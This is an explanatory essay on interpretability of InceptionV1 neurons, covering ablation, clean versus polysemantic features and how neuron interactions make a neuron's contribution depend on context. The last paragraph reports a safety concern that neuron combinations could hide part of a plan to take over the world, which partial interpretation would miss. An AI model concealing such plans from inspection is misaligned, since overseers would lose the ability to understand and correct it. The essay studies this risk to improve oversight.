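If Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, researchers could describe its neurons without first training a second network. Ablating a neuron would remove one recognisable feature, or one family of related features, so it would be easier to guess which classes the network would then recognise less well. For example, if 4e:55 detects V shapes, removing it should hurt recognition of foxes and bullet trains as well as cats and cars, but should have less effect on pictures in which those objects look round.

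But knowing what a neuron responds to isn't enough to know whether it helps. The wheel detector W in the car and bus example responds only to wheels, yet it helps, hurts or is redundant depending on the picture. None of the difficulties in that example involved polysemantic neurons or superposition.

Some of Cammarata's clean neurons may even be harder to credit individually than the messy ones they replace. "Faces the camera" is no evidence for a car over a dog until other neurons supply the rest. Suppose P detects that pose, B detects a car body, and a neuron in the next layer responds to the front of a car:

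car front = max(0, P + B − 1)

If P and B are both 1, the output is 1. Switching off either or both reduces it to 0, which is the same positive interaction that L and Y had on the partly yellow bus. If another neuron combines P with fur in the same way, P supports "dog" in one picture and "car" in another, even though it means the same thing in both.

Hindustan Times reports a related safety concern from Nanda, that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture. He says a neuron for pointed objects could play a quite different part when it is active together with another neuron, such as one for socks, and the combination could be part of a plan to take over the world. In InceptionV1, the car detector already depends on how windows, wheels and car bodies are arranged, and a correct name for each of those neurons doesn't include the arrangement.
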